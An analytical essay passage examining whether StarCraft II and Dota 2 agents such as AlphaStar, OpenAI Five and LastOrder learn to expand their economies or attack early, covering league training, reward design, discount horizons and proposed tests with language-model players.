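|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | Current main agents and frozen players of every kind | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | Main agents, current or frozen | Each time it adds a frozen copy to the league |
| League exploiter | 6, two per race | Frozen players of every kind | One time in four when it adds a frozen copy |

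All 12 agents trained at once. Main agents added frozen copies of themselves to the league at regular intervals. A main exploiter added a copy of itself when it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games. A league exploiter did so when it beat every player in the league that often. Either type of exploiter could also add a copy after a time limit. By the end of the 44 days, the league had almost 900 players.

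DeepMind compares an exploiter to a friend who exposes a player's flaws in practice instead of trying to beat everybody. In the simplified Protoss set-up described earlier, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

Main agents played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against frozen players from the whole league. The remaining 15% were against past main exploiters and older main agents that they could no longer beat. If agent A beats frozen player B in a proportion x of their games, the league gave B the weight

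f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

and chose B with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of all candidates. A larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. A player that A always beats has a weight of zero.

### How exploiters keep rushes in training

Suppose that a main agent has only three frozen opponents and that p is 2. The win rates here are invented.

| Frozen opponent | Main agent's win rate | Weight | Share of games |
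|---|---|---|---|
| Old main agent that expands | 90% | 0.01 | 2% |
| Player that makes a timing attack | 70% | 0.09 | 20% |
| Exploiter that rushes with cannons | 40% | 0.36 | 78% |

The cannon rush makes up most of these games until the main agent learns to stop it. Once the main agent wins 95% of its games against the cannon rush, the rush's share falls to about 2%, and the timing attack makes up 88%. If the main agent later gets worse at stopping the rush, the rush's share rises again. The league could detect this decline even when the two players seldom met in training, because DeepMind ran separate games to keep its win-rate estimates up to date.

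Main agents can thus keep training against rushes long after they stop using them. Exploiters can also introduce new rushes. A main exploiter that restarts from the imitation policy can already play the rushes from the human games, and it only has to find one that the current main agents handle badly, even if that rush would fail against every other opponent.

Ordinary self-play lacks this protection. If both copies of an agent stop rushing, neither practices defending, and a rush may start to work again. Vinyals and colleagues measured this forgetting by each agent's lowest win rate against its past versions. That rate averaged 46% with ordinary self-play and about 70% with the mixture of self-play and frozen opponents.

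The league also contained rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. The researchers found around 3 million cycles that involved an exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, while the exploiters kept finding narrow strategies that beat some players and lost to others.

Vinyals and colleagues don't report how many exploiters rushed. The league's design allows early attacks to survive in training, and at least some probably did, but it can't show how common they were.

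### What the unit counts leave out

DeepMind illustrated the January league's progress with a chart of the units its agents built. The chart weights agents by the league's Nash distribution, the mixture of players that the rest of the league can exploit least. Researchers calculate this mixture from the win rates between players, in much the same way as the equilibrium between greedy growth, safe play and rushes. Agents that add nothing to the mixture get a weight of zero.

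If one agent has a weight of 60% and builds 20 Stalkers a game, and another has 40% and builds five, the chart shows 14. A new agent can change this number by taking weight from the others, even if they play as before. In the October league, DeepMind created one player on day 20. It joined the Nash distribution that day and dropped out five days later, when newer agents dominated it completely.

In both leagues, the newest players had the most weight. This is good evidence that later strategies beat earlier ones, but much weaker evidence about the economy. Vinyals and colleagues removed workers from their October chart to make it clearer, and they divided every unit count by the count of the most common unit. The chart would therefore look the same if the agents had doubled their income and built twice as many of every unit.

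According to Irpan, Stalkers and Zealots, the first soldiers a Protoss player can build, dominate the January chart. A Protoss economy needs dozens of workers, so DeepMind apparently left them out of this chart too. The chart's totals cover the whole game, so they don't show when an agent built its second base or first attacked. A rise in expensive units may reflect a higher income, but it could also come from longer games or from an objective like the one that rewarded Disruptors.

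### The matches against TLO and MaNa

DeepMind picked the agents that played TLO and MaNa from the league's Nash distribution. According to Irpan, the agents generally built workers continuously, even when this delayed their second base. They built many Stalkers, raided and flanked the enemy army until it was weak, and then attacked with everything. The agents varied, and one relied on large numbers of Disruptors.

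Irpan describes the decisive attacks as timing pushes. To make them, the agents gave up, or at least postponed, the second base. They never gave up worker production, so the attacks weren't rushes in the narrow sense.

The combination is understandable because, as the earlier payback times show, workers are a safer investment than a second base when an early attack is likely, and a base adds little until there are workers to fill it.

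Eight extra workers cost 400 minerals, the same as a Protoss base. They add about 200 minerals a minute while crowded onto the first base, and about 270 a minute more as soon as the player moves them to a finished second base. AlphaStar may therefore have built extra workers to prepare for expansion rather than to replace it.

Testing this would require counting workers minute by minute and noting when each player started a second base and first attacked. Anyone could do so from the replays DeepMind released of all the games, but Irpan gives only the general pattern. It therefore remains unclear how much later than MaNa the agents expanded and how many more workers they had.

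The exhibition game that MaNa won shows that economic growth isn't enough on its own, because AlphaStar invested successfully but failed to turn its income into a better army. One viewer wrote that by about the eighth minute AlphaStar had three bases to MaNa's two and was far ahead. But it kept building basic units and didn't buy the weapon upgrades that MaNa bought. MaNa repeatedly flew two Immortals, heavily armoured ground units, to the edge of AlphaStar's base, and each time AlphaStar marched its whole army back to meet them. MaNa used the time to build a stronger army, and won.

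### Spare workers as insurance

Human players had built large numbers of workers before, but they often stopped short of the maximum a base can use because each extra worker adds less income. Irpan suggests that AlphaStar's surplus also served as protection. If a raid kills some workers, the others spend less time waiting to mine, so income falls by less than it would without the surplus.

In the earlier example, a player with 16 workers lost a quarter of their income when a raid killed four. A player with 24 workers earns about 1,143 minerals a minute, and losing four cuts this by only 9%, to 1,042.

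The benefit is smaller if the player quickly replaces the dead workers. Suppose a base finishes one replacement every 12 seconds. Before all four are replaced, the player with 16 workers loses about 118 minerals of income, and the player with 24 loses about 50. The spare workers save fewer than 70 minerals, a poor return on the 400 they cost if protection were their only purpose. As protection, they are useful mainly against heavy raids. If the raid kills eight workers, the spares save about 240 minerals, because the losses are larger and take longer to repair.

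AlphaStar probably faced heavy raids in training. DeepMind mentions Oracle raids alongside the extra workers, and the Protoss agent that later played on the public server killed 20 or more of its opponent's workers in several games. An agent that usually faces such raids would benefit more from spare workers than a human whose opponents raid less effectively. DeepMind published no test of this explanation, such as training agents against opponents that never raid and checking whether they still build extra workers.

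In early 2019, players discussed copying the idea. Almost two years later, a follower of the GSL, South Korea's top StarCraft II league, wrote that the league had hosted 1,003 games since the demonstration and that he knew of none in which a professional built surplus workers to protect against raids. Some professionals built too many for other reasons, such as being trapped on one base by an enemy army or preparing to move workers to a new base. He concluded that professionals thought AlphaStar was wrong.

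This is fairly good evidence that the habit didn't spread, though it relies on one person's memory and on guesses about the players' motives. It is weaker evidence that AlphaStar made a mistake, because the GSL includes all three races, while AlphaStar had played only Protoss against Protoss on one map. A choice can also be right for a player with AlphaStar's control and opponents but wrong for a human.

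Imitation of human players is less likely to explain AlphaStar's extra workers than its ordinary worker production. None of the objectives DeepMind described rewarded building workers, so the agents more likely built the extra ones because doing so helped them win, or at least did them little harm.

### Openings by race in October 2019

The final version of AlphaStar played 30 games with each race on the public server. *Rethinking of AlphaStar* (Liu, 2021) summarises the replays of all 90 games. Its notes list AlphaStar's main choices in order but rarely include when it made them. They also contain some errors. For example, one opponent labelled Zerg uses Terran units. The last column gives AlphaStar's rating on Blizzard's scale.

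| AlphaStar's race | Usual opening | Wins and losses | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | Adepts, then Oracles, usually after a second base unless the opponent was also Protoss | 25–5 | 6,275 |
| Terran | Second base first in 25 games, a bunker first in five | 18–12 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | Second base first in all 30 games, then Ravagers in 28 | 18–12 | 5,835 |

One of the Protoss wins hardly counts, because the opponent quit one second into the game. Vinyals and colleagues' formula gives a player with the Protoss agent's rating about a 78% chance of beating a player with the Zerg agent's rating.

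In Liu's table of games, AlphaStar's Protoss agent opened with a second base in 14 of the 15 games against Terran and Zerg opponents for which he lists an opening. He lists an early second base in none of 12 games against other Protoss players. The agent evidently adjusted its investment to the opponent's race, although it could have learned the difference from human games. This is more variation than Liu suggests when he calls AlphaStar's strategies dull and nearly identical from game to game.

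The Terran agent built a bunker in five games, and in all five the opponent attacked early. Bunkers protect soldiers but produce no income, so the agent seems to have put defence before growth when it saw a threat, as a player should if it invests only when that is worthwhile. In another game, the agent's scout missed two barracks that the opponent had hidden nearby, and the agent expanded and lost.

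### The claim that Zerg agents relied on early attacks

Some players who studied the ladder games argued that AlphaStar's Zerg agents had settled on early attacks that a prepared opponent could easily stop. They said this also hurt AlphaStar's Protoss and Terran agents, which would never learn to beat a Zerg that played for a long game if the league had none.

Liu's notes support the claim that the Zerg agent was predictable. In 28 of 30 games, it followed its second base with Ravagers, artillery units that can attack fairly early. Exploiters were supposed to prevent this sort of narrowing. DeepMind warns that an agent may practise whichever strategy is easiest to improve and neglect the others until they no longer work. Something like this may have happened to the Zerg agent.

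But these attacks weren't rushes, because the agent expanded first every time. Liu describes at least five of them as timing attacks. In two of those games the opponent had already built a third base, which is when a timing attack should work best. The attacks were also hard to stop. The Zerg agent won seven of its 13 games against players whom Liu lists as Grandmasters.

Predictability also hurt the agent less than it would in a tournament. AlphaStar played anonymously, so an opponent usually had no reason to expect Ravagers. Vinyals and colleagues note that their test therefore didn't measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly.

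The Zerg agent seems to have had nearly the opposite problem. In seven of its 12 losses, the opponent attacked early, often with cannons or other defensive buildings beside the agent's new base. Liu found that the agent never sent a worker to scout, relying instead on slow flying units called Overlords. He suggests that this may have been to keep every worker mining. If so, the agent lost more games by putting economic growth ahead of defense than by attacking too soon.

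The other two agents had similar trouble. At least 14 of AlphaStar's 29 losses across the three races involved early attacks. Several of these attacks were cannon rushes, a strategy DeepMind's researchers had included among their test opponents. AlphaStar had practised against rushes, but its expansions were still vulnerable to people who varied the attack. In one game, an opponent protected a cannon by squeezing it between two other buildings, and AlphaStar's workers split up and failed to destroy it.

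The agents' results against human Zerg players don't fit the second part of the claim. The Protoss agent won ten of 12 games against them and the Terran agent ten of 15, for a combined 20 of 27, or 74%. Against the other two races, the agents won 23 of 33, or 70%. The samples are small and the opponents differed in strength, so the agents could still have had a weakness against Zerg. They did lose some long games in the way the critics describe. In one, the Terran agent lost its army to Ultralisks, a powerful late Zerg unit. In another, the Protoss agent kept walking its army into invisible Lurkers without building anything to detect them.

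### Unit control as a rival explanation

AlphaStar may have won with early armies because it controlled its units better than a human can. In his fourth game against AlphaStar, MaNa had a strong force of Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers. AlphaStar built Stalkers anyway and attacked with three groups at once, teleporting them short distances to strike and retreat. It gradually destroyed the Immortals. Irpan thought that building so many Stalkers might be a good choice only for a player with superhuman control.

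Better control gives a player less need to out-produce the opponent and more reason to attack while armies are small. If it makes an army fight as though it were 20% larger, a player with 2,000 minerals' worth of soldiers gains the equivalent of 400 minerals, the price of a second base.

AlphaStar's speed is hard to compare with a human player's. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute and MaNa averaged 270. AlphaStar's fastest five seconds were also slower than his. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) found that MaNa reached his top speed early in the game by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its top speed in battle, where nearly every action mattered.

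Korzekwa then examined 15 replays of games between fast professionals. In combat, they usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute, measured over five seconds, and he found no clear peak above about 450. AlphaStar peaked at nearly 500 or more in every win over MaNa. Korzekwa had to judge which actions belonged to combat, and he says he is no expert. Still, the gap is large, and he concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed. The January agents could also see every visible part of the map at once, which made it easier to fight in several places.

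DeepMind attributed AlphaStar's wins to better decisions in large-scale strategy and in battle, rather than to faster clicking. But MaNa rated unit control as its greatest strength and the reason it beat him.

Speed alone can't explain how well AlphaStar played, because earlier StarCraft programs used thousands of actions a minute and came nowhere near professional level. Irpan points out that good control also includes deciding when to fight and when to retreat. A commenter in the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* thought that AlphaStar was especially good at predicting who would win a battle, and that TLO and MaNa lost several fights they had misjudged. Another commenter, replying to *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, argued that skill at StarCraft means working out the right action quickly. That is a reasonable answer to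 the complaint that AlphaStar's speed was unfair, but the speed still made early armies more effective.

The October agents had much stricter limits. In ladder replays that players believed to be AlphaStar's, Korzekwa saw peaks of about 380 actions a minute, outside combat. TLO said that its control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman, although he had advised DeepMind on the limits and was an author of the paper. Liu was less satisfied. The Protoss agent never misclicked, and it averaged 182 useful actions a minute against its opponents' 154. After subtracting camera movements, he estimated 124 against 78.

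AlphaStar still raided early under these limits, so it didn't need superhuman speed to do so. The comparison can't isolate the effect of speed, because DeepMind also changed the camera, the maps, the races and the league. In a DeepMind experiment that came closer to isolating it, raising the limit on actions made agents weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents allowed more actions may have refined their unit control rather than learning varied strategies. They didn't report whether those agents also built fewer workers or expanded later.

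Precise control can also make growth safer. In one of Liu's examples, Zerglings broke into AlphaStar's base. A human would normally have pulled the workers away, but AlphaStar used them to fight back, rotating the wounded ones out of the fight, and killed every Zergling while losing two workers. An agent that can do this loses less to early attacks, so it can spend more on workers and less on soldiers. Good control may help explain AlphaStar's extra workers as well as its early attacks.

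## What agents learned from winning alone, and from text

OpenAI Five earned rewards for gold, and AlphaStar learned to manage its economy from people. A cleaner test would reward an agent only for winning, give it no human examples, and record when it invested and when it attacked. A few smaller experiments meet some of these conditions, and their results differ.

### OpenAI's win-only team

Berner and colleagues ran a small experiment in which a team of five heroes learned through self-play, with the result of the match as the only reward. The team reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On this scale, an agent that acts at random has a rating of 0, and a team rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins about 80% of games. A hand-written agent that can beat beginners but not experienced amateurs is rated about 100, so the team trained only on match results should have beaten it nearly every time.

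The result surprised the researchers, who had considered the shaped reward important for successful training. Learning from wins alone was still much slower. In other small experiments, OpenAI's standard set-up with the shaped reward passed a skill rating of 175 in about a week, and the full-scale Rerun agent reached 210 in 13 days.

The researchers also watched the win-only team play. It seemed less effective than the shaped agent early in a match, but it had learned to coordinate fights toward the end. They give no figures for gold, experience or attack timing.

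A team that had learned either to rush or to farm should have been strong early, since a rush is an early attack and heroes do much of their farming in the opening. The team rewarded only for winning apparently did neither especially well. It must have earned some gold, because killing creeps and heroes brings gold automatically, but nobody reported whether it tried to earn more.

An agent that learns only from wins and losses is likely to open weakly, whichever opening is best. For example, winning a late fight might raise a team's chance of victory from 50% to 80%, while farming well in the third minute might raise it from 50% to 52%. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the first effect would take fewer than 40 games with each choice, and detecting the second would take about 9,800. The effect of early gold is harder to detect because so many later events also affect the result.

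OpenAI's data collection adds to the problem. Its machines sent games to the learning program in pieces of about 34 seconds, so a 45-minute match made about 80 pieces, and only the last contained the result. For the others, the program used its own estimate of how the match would go. Those estimates improve first near the end of the match, when the result is near, and only gradually for earlier parts.

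OpenAI also gave the win-only team a horizon of one hour, while the shaped agent it was compared with had three minutes. The table shows roughly how much of the reward for winning is left at different times before the end of a match.

| Time before the end | Three-minute horizon | One-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 72% | 98% |
| 10 minutes | 4% | 85% |
| 30 minutes | 0.005% | 61% |
| 45 minutes | 0.00003% | 47% |

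With the shorter horizon, a team rewarded only for winning would have had almost no incentive to play the opening well. OpenAI therefore had good reason to change both the reward and the horizon, but the comparison can't separate their effects. A longer horizon lets early investment count, but it also makes the signal noisier because more later events affect each estimate. An agent with the shaped reward and a one-hour horizon would have helped show which change weakened the opening, but Berner and colleagues don't describe one.

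The run is limited evidence about growth for two other reasons. The comparison agent otherwise had the same settings, so a script presumably still chose the items for both teams, and neither had to learn how to spend its gold. Switching off the partial rewards also removed the penalty for leaving an assigned lane, which had kept the shaped agent's heroes from crowding together. If the win-only heroes farmed less, the missing penalty may partly explain it.

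OpenAI had already tried a win-only reward in the one-against-one version of Dota 2. In its June 2018 report, it rated that agent at 70, about the level of a semi-professional, and its best one-against-one agent at 90. The win-only agent also trained about ten times more slowly. These ratings can't be compared with the 155 because they come from a different contest. The one-against-one game also leaves out much of the choice between growth and attack, since each side has only one hero and no teammates who could farm elsewhere while the others push.

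Both runs show that an agent can become fairly good at Dota 2 without any direct reward for gathering, but they give little support to the prediction that it will put growth first. Berner and colleagues called the trade-offs of such rewards an interesting direction for future work.

### The agent that attacked with its workers

The best-known story about an agent choosing attack over growth predates AlphaStar. An early DeepMind agent reportedly sent its workers to attack as soon as the match began and won half its games that way. PC Gamer's *Blizzard will show off Google's Deepmind AI in StarCraft 2* repeated the story in January 2019 and attributed it to Blizzard.

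The earlier account is Blizzard's *Recap* of a November 2018 panel at BlizzCon, its fan convention. According to the recap, the agent had begun to grasp the basic rules when it started "immediately worker rushing its opponent", and it succeeded 50% of the time against the built-in AI at the "Insane" difficulty. *BlizzCon 2018 StarCraft II* (Hernandez, 2018), a fan site's transcript, lists Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind, one of the agent's developers, among the speakers, although the recap's wording is Blizzard's.

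Blizzard's summary is a respectable source for the fact that the worker rush happened, but a poor one for why. It doesn't give the agent's reward, its race, the map or the number of games, and 50% could mean five games out of ten. The agent may have had a shaped reward, so the worker rush doesn't necessarily show what an agent does when it is rewarded only for winning, although people sometimes cite it that way.

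A worker rush is the most extreme attack available. Twelve workers bring in about 700 minerals a minute, and the attacker gives up all of that income while they are away from the mineral field. "Insane" is the strongest of the built-in opponents that cheat. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (Opanowicz, 2021) explains that these opponents get advantages such as double income. Extra income is of little use against a worker rush, because the attack arrives before the opponent has finished a building that can turn minerals into soldiers.

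For a beginner, a 50% chance against "Insane" is very good. Opanowicz's agent, trained on human games, could run a simple economy but won only five of 300 games against "Hard", five levels lower. An agent that can't yet manage a base may well have no better plan than the worker rush.

An early attack is also easy to discover by chance. Vinyals explained in an interview why exploration was the central difficulty. Workers mine automatically at the start of a match, so nearly any random order makes things worse by taking them away from the minerals. To benefit from a second base, an agent must select a worker, send it to a suitable place, have enough minerals, order the building, wait for it and then move more workers there. If the agent got each of these six steps right by chance one time in a hundred, it would complete the sequence once in a trillion attempts. Selecting the workers and ordering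 an attack takes only two steps, so at the same odds it would happen once in 10,000 attempts.

The agent's first preference for attack may therefore reflect what it could find rather than what works best. David Silver, another of the project's leaders, told players in January 2019 that an early agent, possibly the same one, had learned entirely through self-play and beaten the built-in opponents with basic strategies. He added that human data gave later agents a much wider range of strategies.

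According to Blizzard, after DeepMind gave the agent replays of human games, it began to play standard strategies based on economic growth and to defend against cannon rushes. As with AlphaStar, the economic strategies appeared once the agent had human data. The agent that Vinyals and colleagues later trained without such data was very weak, so there is no sign that DeepMind's agents were about to discover expansion by themselves.

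The worker rush also comes closer than anything else in the record to contradicting the weakest of the three predictions, that every winning policy gathers some resources. But an agent that wins half its games isn't beating its opponent regularly, and the built-in AI may have handled this attack badly. A human defender has just as many workers, can fight back with them, and can keep producing more.

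### LastOrder and the choice of when to expand

*Macro Action Selection with Deep Reinforcement Learning in StarCraft* (Xu, Kuang and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest case of an agent that invested against one opponent and not against another. The agent, LastOrder, plays Zerg in the first StarCraft. It periodically picks one of 54 large-scale actions, such as producing zerglings, building another base or raiding with a particular unit, and hand-written code carries out the details. LastOrder learned without human replays, but its developers had given it expansion as a single action, so it never faced the six-step search that Vinyals described.

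The researchers first trained it against six scripted programs on one map. Three of them, including Ximp and Skynet, play Protoss. Skynet attacks early, while Ximp spends the early game behind many defensive buildings, with few soldiers and no raids. Ximp then attacks with Carriers, expensive flying warships. Xu and colleagues call this a rush, but it comes in the middle of the game, after a long build-up.

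After 24 hours of training on 1,000 machines, LastOrder won nearly all its games against almost all of the six opponents. Against Ximp, it quickly took several bases and produced workers, then built Scourges, flyers that take few resources to make and destroy Carriers by crashing into them. Its larger economy let it build the army that finished the match. Against Skynet, it began with defensive buildings and soldiers.

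We would expect this behaviour from an agent that invests when the investment is worthwhile. If the opponent never attacks early, the probability q in the earlier calculation is close to zero, and nearly any investment that recovers its resources in time is worth making. Against Skynet, q is high. LastOrder had the same reward in both cases, so a general tendency to gather can't explain the difference.

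The network had to tell Ximp and Skynet apart, and both play the same race. Its memory takes in the state of the match every ten seconds. When the researchers removed the memory and left only the latest observation, the network did slightly worse against both opponents.

LastOrder's reward was not win-only, however. It came once, at the end of the match, and depended on the scores that the game itself calculates from each side's units, buildings and resources:

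reward = γᵗ × (own score − enemy score) / (the larger of the two scores)

Here t is the length of the match. Leaving out the discount, an agent that loses with a score of 3,000 against 4,000 gets −0.25, while one that loses with 1,000 against 4,000 gets −0.75. A bigger economy therefore reduced LastOrder's penalty for losing. The discount also shrank the penalty as the match went on, so a losing agent did better by holding out.

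The formula doesn't always favour growth. A quick attack that ends with 1,500 against 300 earns 0.8, while a long victory with 9,000 against 3,000 earns 0.67. But many agents lose every match at first, and they can improve their reward by building more.

Xu and colleagues then replaced this reward with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. LastOrder's win rate against Ximp stayed at about 0% throughout training. To beat Ximp, an agent has to build up, survive the Carriers and then win a long game. Until it has done all of that at least once, every attempt earns the same −1. The researchers attribute the failure to the lack of guidance from this reward, which they consider worst against strong opponents.

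LastOrder thus couldn't learn from wins alone to beat the opponent against which it most clearly needed to expand its economy. This matters for the argument about convergence because a second base was clearly useful. The same program, with the same list of actions, won by expanding once it also received some reward during the game. Xu and colleagues don't describe how the win-only version played, so it may have attacked too soon, expanded and then lost to the Carriers, or never settled on a strategy.

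LastOrder's skill at choosing an opening may also have been rather narrow, since an agent can learn that it is safe to expand against Ximp without learning to judge when expansion is safe in general. The researchers trained it against all 28 programs from a 2017 competition and it won 83% of 8,000 games, but those opponents couldn't adapt to it from game to game. In the 2018 competition it came 11th of 25. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to rivals that controlled their units better and to Terran programs unlike the few it had practised against.

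### A student project with one rush and two economies

Opanowicz's project, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Wrocław, was far smaller than AlphaStar. He trained his agents on one computer with a single graphics card, and they played Protoss on one map. A neural network first learned to imitate human players from about 18,000 recorded games, then trained by reinforcement learning against the game's built-in opponents.

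The reward depended mostly on the result of the match, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but it also included small amounts for destroying enemy units and buildings and for collecting resources. Mining 10,000 minerals earned 0.1, while destroying buildings that had cost 3,000 minerals earned 0.3. Per mineral, destroying buildings therefore earned ten times as much as mining.

Opanowicz tried three ways of keeping the training stable. In the first, the agent kept learning to predict human actions while it learned from rewards, and it played only against the "Easy" Zerg opponent. It discovered a simple rush. It built several Gateways, which produce the basic Protoss soldiers, made about ten Zealots fairly quickly and attacked in small waves.

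The other two agents were penalized for departing from the policy trained only to imitate humans, much as AlphaStar was. They played against a mixture of "Easy" and "Medium" opponents. They too began with many Gateways, but then built a considerable number of workers and bases, as well as flying units and defensive buildings.

The agents that invested faced harder opponents, but they also had a higher discount factor, 0.999 instead of the rushing agent's 0.995. That lengthens the horizon from 200 steps to 1,000. A step is one action, and the agent decides how long to wait before the next, so steps don't convert exactly to minutes. At 100 actions a minute, the horizons would be two minutes and ten. By the earlier arithmetic, a second base takes longer than two minutes to return the resources spent on it, even when the workers for it already exist. The rush could be due to the short horizon,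 the weak opponent or the missing penalty. Opanowicz suspects the missing penalty.

Each agent played 100 games against each race at each difficulty, and the table combines the results for all three races.

| Agent | Wins in 300 games against "Medium" | Wins in 300 games against "Hard" |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60 | 5 |
| First agent, which rushed | 151 | 44 |
| Second agent, with more workers and bases | 168 | 28 |
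| Third agent, with more workers and bases | 192 | 12 |

The two agents that built up their economies did better than the rushing agent against "Medium", which they had trained against. Against "Hard", which none of the agents had faced, the rushing agent won more often than either of them. Agents this unskilled apparently had a better chance against a stronger opponent if they ended the match early, because a larger economy gave them more to defend and manage, and a longer match gave the opponent more time to exploit their mistakes.

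The rush worked well only against some opponents. It won 83 of 100 games against "Medium" Terrans but only 21 against "Medium" Protoss. Opanowicz thinks this is because Terrans have no melee soldiers and the built-in AI controls its ranged units badly. If the rush had been tested only against Terrans, it would have looked like the better strategy at both levels.

Larger projects after AlphaStar don't fill the gap. Opanowicz mentions two that reduced the enormous amount of computing AlphaStar needed by restricting the agent to one race playing against itself. SCC played Terran and TStarBot-X played Zerg. Both started from human replays, as AlphaStar had, so their expansions may also have come from imitation rather than from learning to win. They are useful for studying how a league improves an agent that already builds an economy, but much less useful for finding out whether an agent would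 learn to build one without replays.

### Language models that follow a written plan

Since 2023, researchers have also had large language models play StarCraft II. In TextStarCraft II, an environment made for these models, a program converts the state of the match into text. The model replies with high-level decisions, such as training a worker or building another base, and scripts carry them out.

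*Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) improved on the first such players by adding expert tactical knowledge to the prompt, the instructions a model receives before it answers. It also had the model handle its more important tasks separately from the rest. Its player was the first in that environment to defeat "Elite", the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat. Some players rank "Elite" at about the Silver or Gold league, according to Opanowicz, which is well below the level AlphaStar reached.

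When this player expands, the most obvious reason is that people who know the game told it how to play. Expert advice is a sensible way to get a player that wins, which is what the researchers wanted. But like OpenAI's item script or the human build orders in AlphaStar's training, the prompt gives the agent a conclusion about resources that it would otherwise have had to reach itself.

Taking the advice out of the prompt wouldn't solve the problem, because a language model was probably trained on many online StarCraft guides that tell beginners to keep producing workers and to expand at a certain time. A model told only to "win the match" might follow that advice whether or not it understood why it works.

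In *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025), the SC2Arena environment covers all three races and lets the models issue more detailed orders. StarEvolve is a player built for it, in which one component plans, another turns the plan into actions and a third checks them. Its developers also trained the model further on the highest-scoring examples from its own games.

That last step is a kind of learning from results, so it could in principle provide some evidence of what success encourages, depending on how games are scored. If the system gives credit for a large economy, games with many workers are more likely to become training examples, and the model will build more workers for the same reason that OpenAI Five farmed creeps. If it counts only victories, a change in worker count between training rounds would be better evidence, though the model would still have started from human writing.

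The usual measurements don't help much either, because they don't show when a player expanded or first attacked. Studies of these players mainly report how often they beat the built-in opponents. TextStarCraft II also takes other measurements, including how fully a player spends its resources and how long it sits at its population limit, but a player who spends every mineral on Zealots can do as well on these measures as one who spends them on workers and bases.

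To test how much of the behaviour comes from the instructions, researchers could give the same model two prompts of equal length and quality, one recommending a fast expansion and the other a rush. If the model follows both recommendations, its expansion is very weak evidence of its own judgement.

Researchers could also change the game so that the usual advice on when to expand becomes wrong. Suppose a Terran base cost 1,200 minerals instead of 400, and the model was told this. For a player who moves eight surplus workers to the new base, the payback time would rise from 161 seconds to about 339. A model that weighs the cost of a base against its return should then expand later, or not at all if it expects an early attack, while a model that repeats a guide would expand at the usual time.

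A model that passed this test would show that it can work out when resources are useful. That would be some evidence for the first half of the convergence argument, that a capable planner with a goal recognises the means to it. It would not be evidence for or against the second half, that training an agent to win produces such a planner, because the model would have learned the ability by predicting text.
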